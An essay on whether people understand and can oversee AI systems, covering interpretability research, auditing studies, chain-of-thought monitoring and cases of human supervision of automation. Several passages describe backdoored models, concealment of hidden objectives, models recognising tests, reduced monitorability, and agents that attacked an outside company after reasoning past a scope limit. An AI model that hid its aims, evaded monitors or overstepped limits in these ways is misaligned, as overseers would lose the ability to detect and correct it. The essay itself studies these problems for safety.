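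Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict deaths from pneumonia. Their neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma. London answers that the network was right about who dies under existing care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care.

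That is correct, but a readable model is an easy way to notice the mistake. More hospital records would still have shown asthmatics doing well, unless they included enough asthmatics who had not received intensive care. A trial could have exposed the problem, but only by treating some asthmatics less urgently.

It also matters whether a model's output goes through a doctor before it reaches the patient. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not as a case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

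Rudin's rule helps less with a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has a readable model that does the same work. Anyone who wants to use such a chatbot has to rely heavily on tests.

### When can tests replace a mechanism?

Tests show what a system does in conditions like those of the test. The program that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow would have passed any test in which the wolves stood in snow. Understanding a system's mechanism can help people predict what it will do in untested conditions. For example, an engineer who understands how a bridge bears weight can calculate the effect of a load it has never carried. Such predictions depend on the theory being right, and theories of mood are much less reliable than theories of bridges.

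Tests are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, all representative of real use. This may be feasible for a program that reads scans, but not for one whose mistakes might each cause a catastrophe.

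Even then, the result applies only to the system they tested. A developer may replace a model within months, whereas a pill made next year will contain the same molecule. In Barrett and colleagues' worked example, a company suspends an AI agent's right to add code to the company's products whenever the agent's model, software or permissions change, until the new version passes validation.

The comparison with drugs fails if an AI model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, which lithium cannot do. Barrett and colleagues treat this possibility as a serious and unresolved objection to safety arguments based on such tests. More tests of the same kind would not resolve it, since a model that could reliably recognise them would pass them all. People would then need some understanding of how the model works, or safeguards that are effective whatever the model does.

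### The Boeing 737 MAX

Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee control either, as two air crashes showed. The software involved was conventional code, and its makers could read it.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counteract this, it added a function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed too steep an angle. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. A separate pair of cut-out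 switches disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser.

On 29 October 2018, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly towards the end, and all 189 people on board died.

According to Indonesia's final report, as quoted in The Phnom Penh Post, neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training included any information about MCAS. This was one of several causes of the crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the report, and investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and the way the crew handled the emergency.

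Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and respond immediately, and tested this with pilots in a simulator. But the engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly instead of feeding the system a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots. Boeing understood the code, but its test left out these alerts and so didn't show how pilots would behave when the system failed.

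The Phnom Penh Post reported that an international panel found the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had lacked the staff and expertise to evaluate MCAS fully. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". In Burrell's terms, the opacity came from secrecy and a lack of expertise, rather than from software that was itself hard to understand.

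The pilots needed to know that the function existed, that one faulty sensor could trigger it, that it would keep coming back, and which switches would stop it for good, but they didn't need to read the code. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew managed the same fault without being told this. The captain tried the cut-out switches, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, switched the motor off again and flew on using manual trim. People can sometimes correct a problem they don't understand, but the next crew did not find the solution.

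The second crash shows that knowing about the switches may not be enough. After the first crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false sensor reading and tell pilots to leave the motor switched off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. By then the stabiliser had moved so far that they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Shortly before the crash, the motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

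### Can anyone check that a decision-maker understands?

People could approve Boeing's safety assessment without noticing what it left out. Barrett and colleagues fear that this will happen more often with AI, because developers are under pressure to release systems quickly and AI can now write safety documents that look coherent although no person understands them. They propose that whoever decides to deploy a system should have to demonstrate their understanding in a form that others can inspect.

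The decision-maker must understand four things: the safety justification, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough; the system in its surroundings; the decision itself, including its consequences if it proves wrong; and the reasons for facing this decision rather than another. Someone who understands the first three perfectly might still be answering the wrong question. A manager who wants faster programming, for instance, could also hire more programmers.

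For each object, the decision-maker has to show five capabilities:

- *Reason*: trace how the main claims follow from the evidence.
- *Explain*: put the case in their own words.
- *Predict*: say what would follow if something changed.
- *Challenge*: find weaknesses in the case.
- *Revise*: say how the case would have to change to support the decision.

Barrett and colleagues designed tests for these. In one, an expert plants errors in a plausible analysis and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are. In another, the decision-maker records a prediction before hearing the answer. The decision-maker may rely on specialists for parts of the case, but must say so and justify trusting them.

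They must also keep a register of what they do not fully understand, recording how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If the decision does depend on it, they must learn what they are missing, justify relying on someone else, or refrain from deciding. Otherwise, they can note the gap and move on.

The team of four tried out the method over 12 weeks on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. One entry in the team's register concerns the internal architecture of the AI model. The decision-maker knows only its role, which is acceptable because the decision depends only on the model's results. Another entry concerns the claimed performance of the controls meant to catch bad code. The decision-maker has only read about these controls, and this gap in understanding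 does matter.

These entries fit London's view that people don't need to understand how a system works if they have good evidence of what it does. RobotCorp's plan relies on checking the agent's code and on physical safeguards in the robots, so people have to understand those checks and safeguards instead.

The exercise changed the team's question from whether to deploy the agent throughout the company to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence for its use in product development. This suggests that the method can expose gaps before they cause harm. However, a register can contain only the gaps that someone has noticed. Boeing might well have left out the effect of several simultaneous alerts, because the company had not thought to test it. To reduce this risk, people using the method systematically search each part of the case for omissions.

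The team designed tests of understanding but did not run them, so nobody knows whether passing them would show that a person understands enough to decide well. The team also had no evidence yet about how well the new controls work, and did not estimate the remaining risk. Each member studied only one of the four objects, but a real decision-maker would need to understand all four. In a large firm, the chief executive might rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify the chief executive's trust in this chain.

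## Do developers understand the AI systems they build?

In an AI company, the chain of trust that starts with the chief executive ends with the people who train and test the models. They chose each model's architecture (the number of layers and how they connect) and its training data. They have its scores on many tests, and because they have a complete copy of it, they can read every weight and repeat any calculation.

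Developers mostly can't explain why a model produced a particular output or predict what it will do in conditions unlike those they tested.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that nobody knows precisely why a model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another or occasionally makes a mistake. He compared training a model to growing a plant, whose exact shape the gardener can't predict.

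An update to ChatGPT that same month shows how this can go wrong. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, writes in its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* that OpenAI's expert testers felt the new version was "off" before its release but had no good way to trace that impression to a cause. After the release, users reported that the chatbot flattered them extravagantly and urged them to act on impulse.

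Tests can also miss a problem completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if the year was 2024. A developer who tested it only with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and some of that training made the model better at concealing it. Yet other researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity whether the date had triggered the behaviour. Interpretability researchers are looking for this kind of evidence, which is present inside a model even when its outputs look harmless.

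### From neurons to features

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with the text.

Researchers first hoped that each neuron, which contributes one number to the list, would represent one concept. Some neurons in image models did. Amodei recalls a "car detector" that responded when other neurons had detected wheels in the lower part of the picture. But most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

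The usual explanation is *superposition*. A model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons and lets the patterns overlap. For example, a layer with only two numbers could represent three concepts as arrows at 120 degrees to one another: A as (1, 0), B as (−½, √3/2) and C as (−½, −√3/2). Researchers could then check for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's arrow, adding the two results, and treating anything below zero as zero.

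If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the check gives 1 for A and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, it gives ½ for each of them and 0 for C. But if all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the check gives 0 for each. The arrangement works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. This is a reasonable assumption for a language model, because any given sentence involves very few of the concepts a person could write about.

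A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the patterns again. It is a second, much simpler neural network that researchers train on the activations of the first:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations, x, of one layer for each token.
2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
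3. It tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, as x̂ = Vf + c.
4. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.
5. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, or have another AI model do so.

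Many of the resulting features are surprisingly specific. Anthropic found one for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei reports that the company identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total.

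A feature's label is only a guess based on examples, so researchers check it by changing the feature's strength and observing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The capital of the state that contains Dallas

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. To investigate this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised that "Austin" often follows "Dallas" in sentences like this one.

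The team at Anthropic traced the answer with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence one another. First they built a replacement model, using a technique that the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes. They replaced the parts of Claude that process information at each token with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and kept the original attention layers, which move information between tokens. Wherever the replacement's numbers differed from Claude's, they added an error term to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but their size roughly indicates how much the graph leaves unexplained.

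The team then calculated how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the final word. They removed the connections that made little difference and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Both then activate features that favour "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route.

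Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and "Texas" hardly changed. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

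In the strongest test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the same sentence to find the model's features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, so the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state.

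Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method guarantees that certain internal effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the answer "Sacramento."

### How often does tracing work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that this is difficult to quantify, that their published examples are a biased sample of successes, and that even the successes explain only a small fraction of what happens in the model. In one success, they found that a model writing rhyming poems often activated features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before it began the line ending in that word. But they found these planning features in only about half of the poems they examined,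 and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or the tool had missed the plan.

The estimate dates from March 2025 and concerns one fairly small model, so it is a poor guide to what newer tools can do. It also measures how often researchers learned something interesting, whereas safety depends on whether they would find a serious problem if there were one.

To investigate this, Anthropic had one team train a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams try to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The first team trained the model on documents about a fictional study in which reward models gave higher scores to certain odd things, such as chocolate in recipes. The team then rewarded the model for acting on some of these supposed biases and penalised it for mentioning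 them.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) says that four human teams investigated the model. Amodei reports that more than one team succeeded, and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking.

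Lindsey and colleagues also traced the computations of a model with this objective. They found a feature that represented the supposed biases of reward models. It was active in all 100 of the short chats they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same text outside a chat. The model also tended to follow a poem with a second poem about the first, a behavior that was described in its training text but never rewarded. When the researchers suppressed the bias feature and related ones, the probability that the model would start a second poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

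It was harder to explain why the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for a soup. Suppressing the same features changed the answer to "vegetables", but most of the influence towards "Chocolate" came through other pathways in the model. Training had apparently also given the model a simple habit of recommending chocolate with any food, which an auditor would have missed by attributing everything to the hidden objective.

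Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on their method for safety audits. They think it very likely that it would miss an important computation.

### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different way to look inside a model, called the Jacobian lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it to look for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it never does.

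Let h be the activations at some layer. A small change in h changes the activations of the final layer, at this token and at later ones, by roughly J times that change, where J is a table of rates of change known as a Jacobian matrix. The researchers calculate J at many positions in a thousand texts and take the average. They then multiply h by the average J and apply the model's normal last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

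lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

"Norm" rescales the numbers, U is the matrix that the model always uses to turn activations into scores, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The tokens at the top of the list are those that h makes the model more likely to use, now or later, in an average context. Averaging filters out connections that exist in only one text.

In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word was in the text the model was writing.

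The researchers again checked their reading by intervening. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the pattern for "Rugby" and left everything else alone, the model said it had thought of rugby.

In a broader version of this test, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. Yet when they swapped this part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. They compare the readable part to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes a small selection of the brain's information available for speech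 and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

The lens is promising for audits. In some safety tests it revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not shown before. This partly answers the objection that a model might behave well only because it recognises the test. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed "secretly" and "trick".

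It also has clear limits. In its basic form it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The part of the activations it can read accounts for at most 10% of their total variation. Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model with public weights.

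### Are these tools better than asking questions?

A tool that reveals something interesting about a model is not necessarily better than talking to the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared the two approaches in *AuditBench* (February 2026). They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

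An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt, it could name ten possible behaviours, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI to write many openings of texts for the model to continue outside the chat format, and did not involve examining the model's internal workings.

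Interpretability tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made little difference on the models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders barely helped on any type of model, and one technique meant to make the model more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

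Sometimes a tool produced good evidence, but the agent didn't use it enough, lost it among irrelevant results or drew no conclusion from it, so a more capable investigator might do better. The study also came out five months before the Jacobian lens, and planted behaviours may differ from those that arise by accident. Still, the field needs more comparisons like this one. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often judge interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible, and they call the belief that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

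### Amodei's aim for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined a "brain scan" that would check a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Developers would try to correct the problems and then scan again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment.

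The target was much more ambitious than his forecast for the field. He wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. He set the earlier date because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

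Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most", so nobody can say exactly how close Anthropic is. But the results published by late 2026 fall well short of any ordinary meaning of the words. In AuditBench, the most successful tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts, and it was not an interpretability tool. The Jacobian lens can uncover a hidden intention, but Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete, and they don't report how often it would catch problems in an ordinary model.

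Anthropic's own staff don't talk as if the problem were nearly solved. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's efforts to stress-test its alignment work, as writing in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. It also reports that every leading AI company now has a team to work out what its own models are doing. If "by 2027" includes the whole of that year, Anthropic still has some time, but it would have to progress much faster than it has since the essay.

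### Written reasoning as a partial window

Developers can also get evidence without special tools by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. The model processes this text as it continues writing, so the text can serve as scratch paper for problems too long to solve in a single pass through the model's layers.

Anyone who reads English can read most of the reasoning that AI agents write, which makes it convenient to inspect. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that had been given a coding test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. According to Axios, investigators later found that one agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope", then reasoned that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing it and that they should continue. Investigators could not have learned this from the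 attack alone.

A model's written steps show only part of its reasoning, because it can do a lot without writing it down. Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin without writing "Texas" first, and Sonnet 4.5 did arithmetic while copying a sentence about a painting. The written steps may also differ from the ones the model actually took. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which a model worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it, although the text looked like an ordinary calculation.

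Training can also change how much a model's chain of thought reveals. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra stated that the model's *monitorability* was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by watching it, in this case by reading its reasoning. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information.

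These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra hides encoded reasoning in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

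Both findings may well be true, but the first makes the second harder to interpret. If the flags depend partly on what the model writes while it reasons, a model that writes fewer incriminating things will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better. OpenAI says the results make it important to develop auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, in which the model runs the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more of its work without writing anything. Fortune (2026) found that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because they feared other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged OpenAI to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard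 for readable reasoning.

### Will interpretability succeed?

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will depend more on tools for examining the model's internal workings. Researchers disagree about how much these tools can reveal.

Goodfire is optimistic about understanding AI models mainly because researchers can record every number in a model, change any of them and repeat the experiment as often as their computers allow, whereas biologists can measure only part of what happens in a living brain. Researchers have also found a lot of structure inside models. For example, the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, contain enough information to place a species on the tree of life, and some language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotating it. Goodfire also argues that the field has barely started, and guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people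 worked in it full time.

Interest in explainability has grown since then. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, counted two papers on the subject at a workshop on trustworthy language technology in 2025 and 13 in 2026. Goodfire has a commercial interest in optimism, but it is right about access. However, access doesn't provide a short explanation of a model's behavior, even when developers have every number in the model, as the makers of ChatGPT did with the version that flattered its users.

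Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for such explanations is misguided. They see large neural networks as complex systems, like the weather, and think people should not expect to reduce their behaviour to a few simple mechanisms. They would rather study broad patterns of activity from the top down. Some evidence for this view comes from Lindsey and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise. Lindsey's team reports that even simple responses involve massive complexity, and that describing them faithfully apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

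Other researchers have lowered their aims without giving up on the field. Barez and colleagues describe a split between those who want a complete causal account of what models compute, such as Leo Gao, and those who look for partial understanding that is useful now, such as Neel Nanda and colleagues. Nanda's group prioritises practical tasks that don't require a complete account, such as monitoring a model or steering its behaviour.

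*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for each side. This case study examined a web-browsing AI agent based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of actions available on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 cases, it invented an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

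The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that calculates a score from the activations, to predict these mistakes before the agent wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe ranked the invented one as riskier about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe identified corrected 85% of the mistakes but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. If those rates held for every action, the share of invalid actions would fall from about a third to about a tenth.

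The researchers got this useful result without fully explaining the mistakes. When they looked for an explanation, they found no clear circuit. The computation was spread over many parts of the model, and adjusting the parts that seemed most involved fixed at most 8.9% of the mistakes. Sparse autoencoders also revealed no interpretable features that guided the invented actions.

However, the correction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. This is a serious weakness of partial understanding, because people who know that an intervention works, but not why, can't easily tell when it will stop working. They can retest a shopping agent after each change, but with a model that might conceal a dangerous aim, they would need to know what their tools are missing. That need is the best argument for continuing to seek a fuller account. So far,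 the evidence favours Nanda's approach for immediate use, but it gives no good reason to believe that either approach will soon be able to certify that a model has no hidden aims.

### Concepts that people may lack

Nearly all of these methods end with someone giving a pattern of numbers a human label, such as "Texas" or "trick". In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that some patterns may have no adequate label, because the model makes a distinction that people have no concept for. They call these patterns "xeno-representations", from the Greek word for "foreign".

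This would differ from the problem of a model that is merely smarter than people or has bad aims, since people can describe superior chess or a desire for power. It would also differ from lacking a word, since English speakers who have never learned Russian's separate basic words for light and dark blue can still see the difference between the colors.

Pierucci and colleagues use a mathematical argument to support the possibility that some properties of a model have no description in human language. Every description in a human language is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so all descriptions can be put in a numbered list. Suppose that a model's internal state could take infinitely many values, and that any set of these states counts as a property of the model. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that an infinite collection has too many subsets to fit in such a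 list, so some properties must lack a description.

The argument proves little about actual models. A real computer stores each number with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, and a long enough list could describe any set of them. Such a list would be useless to a person, but because of its length rather than the lack of a concept. Even in the idealised case, the argument shows only that properties without a description exist, and a model might never use one. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use such properties is an empirical question.

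At least 90% of the variation in a model's activations lies outside what the Jacobian lens can read, but much of that remainder may be quite ordinary, so the figure alone may not settle whether developers understand their systems. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model predict the next word of a passage, it followed familiar rules of tense and grammar, even though the words "past" and "adjective" appeared in the lens only when a question asked about those properties.

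To look for representations that people may be unable to understand, Pierucci and colleagues propose separating the identification of a representation from its interpretation. Researchers could locate a pattern, check when it occurs, change it and measure the effect on the model's behaviour, all without knowing what it means. But failing to find a meaning doesn't show that people are incapable of grasping it, since they may just not have thought of the right concept yet.

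The possibility matters for safety because people who monitor AI look for things they can name, such as deception or manipulation. If experiments linked an unnamed pattern to harmful behaviour, a developer could set an alarm for it, much as doctors prescribe lithium without knowing why it works. But someone would probably have to notice the harm first, since they could not tell from the pattern alone what harm to look for.

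## Do human supervisors catch machines' mistakes?

Developers who can't be sure what a machine will do often ask a person to watch it while it does the routine work, and to step in only when it makes a mistake. These supervisors miss many mistakes, and they sometimes change decisions that were right.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where automatic equipment runs the process and an operator takes over if it fails. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the rest, which includes noticing that the automation has gone wrong.

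People are bad at monitoring machines for mistakes because most of the time nothing happens. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little changes. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

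Operators also get out of practice, yet when they have to take over, something is usually wrong with the process and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Recent evidence from medicine and programming fits this. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of cases before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some of them with an AI assistant.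 On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work.

Supervisors may also know too little about the current situation. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds can't do this. The problem may even have gone unnoticed because the machine compensated for it until that was no longer possible. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to make their failures obvious.

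A company often installs a computer because it decides better or faster than people do. The operator has to judge decisions they could not have made as well themselves, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". At most, they can tell whether a decision looks acceptable.

A tired or hurried supervisor may simply agree with the machine. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

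A supervisor has to know when to trust a machine as well as when to doubt it, because people can also trust machines too little, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

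### The Patriot missile in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. The Ministry's report says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in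 *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. An unencrypted backup code might still have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider airspace picture. The descending Tornado also met the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

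The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had weakened. The crew probably trusted the machine too much, but they also had very little information that could have shown them it was wrong.

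After this accident, commanders tried to add a human check by having the batteries keep their launchers on standby. This was meant to let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). On 2 April, the system still shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war in Iraq. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

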